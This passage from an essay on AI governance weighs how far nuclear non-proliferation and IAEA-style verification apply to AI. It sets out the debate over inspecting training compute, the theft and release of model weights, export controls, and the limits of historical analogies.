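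Warnings also depend on some similarity, though less than a borrowed institution does. We can learn something about China from the Baruch Plan only if Chinese leaders would see an American AI proposal as Soviet leaders saw the American nuclear one. Spies passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union despite strict security. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord therefore expects that important ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory guarded as well as Los Alamos. This lesson holds if those ideas are about as easy to pass on as the nuclear secrets were. The table suggests that it applies better to training methods than to the weights, which no spy can memorise.

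The nuclear side of the comparison can also cause confusion. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) complain that AI writers switch freely between two kinds of nuclear verification. One is the IAEA's monitoring of civilian material, and the other is arms control, in which states check each other's promises, such as not to deploy a certain missile or test a warhead. The lack of a unit for weights is a problem for an AI version of the IAEA, but it matters less for a treaty between two states to limit large training runs, because such runs leave more physical evidence. Panda and McKeon add that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, so better chips would not be enough to secure an agreement.

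### Testing the objections

Afina and Lewis argue that safeguards like the IAEA's could not work for AI because it is intangible, general-purpose software. The table supports their argument for model weights, which have no mass to measure and can be copied without anything going missing. Chips are different because inspectors can count them. Afina and Lewis mention the supercomputers that training requires, but they emphasize how widely people use the finished models.

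Belfield replies that although the trained model may be intangible, frontier training takes expensive equipment and enormous amounts of power, so inspectors could monitor it as they monitor centrifuges. This is right about new models, and it is a good reason not to dismiss an inspection agency just because the product of training is a file. But monitoring training offers no protection once someone has copied that file.

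The reply also depends on progress continuing to need more computing power. Belfield says the proposals would be much less convincing if algorithms improved enough or developers could spread training over many sites. Part of this has happened. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 through further training alone, which would be easier to miss than a full training run.

Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, apart from the failure to detect Iraq's weapons programme in the 1980s, and Belfield reads most assessments the same way. They disagree only about whether that success would transfer to AI. Afina and Lewis would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits and a gradual launch for each AI product. That would suit a developer that wanted to release a model, but it would not stop anyone from stealing the weights, so other rules would have to protect them.

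AI Frontiers makes a more general case against using non-proliferation as a model for AI. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them. It argues that AI has no such input, since access to chips can be only partly restricted and software spreads. The scarcity row supports this for published weights. But only a few companies have an unpublished frontier model, and each can keep others from getting its model for as long as it keeps the weights secure. The cartel would be short-lived, perhaps six months for each model, and AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can provide this kind of temporary delay.

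The article also objects that nuclear weapons are binary, because having even one old bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. That fits what happens to stolen models as newer ones appear. Yet gradual improvement can still have sudden effects. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and a model completes each one independently with probability *p*. Its chance of finishing the attack unaided is

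*p*²⁰

which is 12 percent if *p* is 0.9 and 82 percent if *p* is 0.99. An improvement of nine percentage points on each step would turn an occasional success into a routine one. Real attackers can retry steps, so the true curve is less steep, but a regulator could reasonably treat a model as dangerous above some level even though no single step had changed much.

AI Frontiers compares the help AI might give weapon builders with the help a country gets from training more physicists, and notes that governments do not regulate physics degrees like weapons. The comparison is fair for a weak model but less apt for a strong one, because a model can be copied overnight while each new physicist takes years to train.

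Gibbons quotes an essay in which Panda and the political scientist Christopher LaRoche write that the nuclear world has no analogue to the public release of a usable and improvable capability. Sastry and colleagues had already conceded much the same about weights, and every entry in the plutonium column is consistent with this. Biology has an analogue. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. It reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full that year. The board faced the same choice as a developer deciding whether to release a new model's weights, and neither can take the information back once it is public.

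Gibbons still finds the nuclear analogy useful for thinking about who decides. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit that power. The head of an AI company can also affect millions of people by releasing a model that some of them will misuse. This use of the analogy doesn't depend on plutonium and weights being similar, so the table doesn't undermine it. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international agreements, as it was with nuclear weapons.

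In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) gives another reason to distrust historical analogies. He argues that people tend to choose stories that ended well, such as the nuclear arms race, which governments survived. Sastry and colleagues find it encouraging that nobody has committed nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, and they partly credit controls on nuclear material, probably rightly. But we have only one history to examine, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to the controls and how much to luck. To the extent that it depended on plutonium being hard to copy, it gives us no reassurance about weights.
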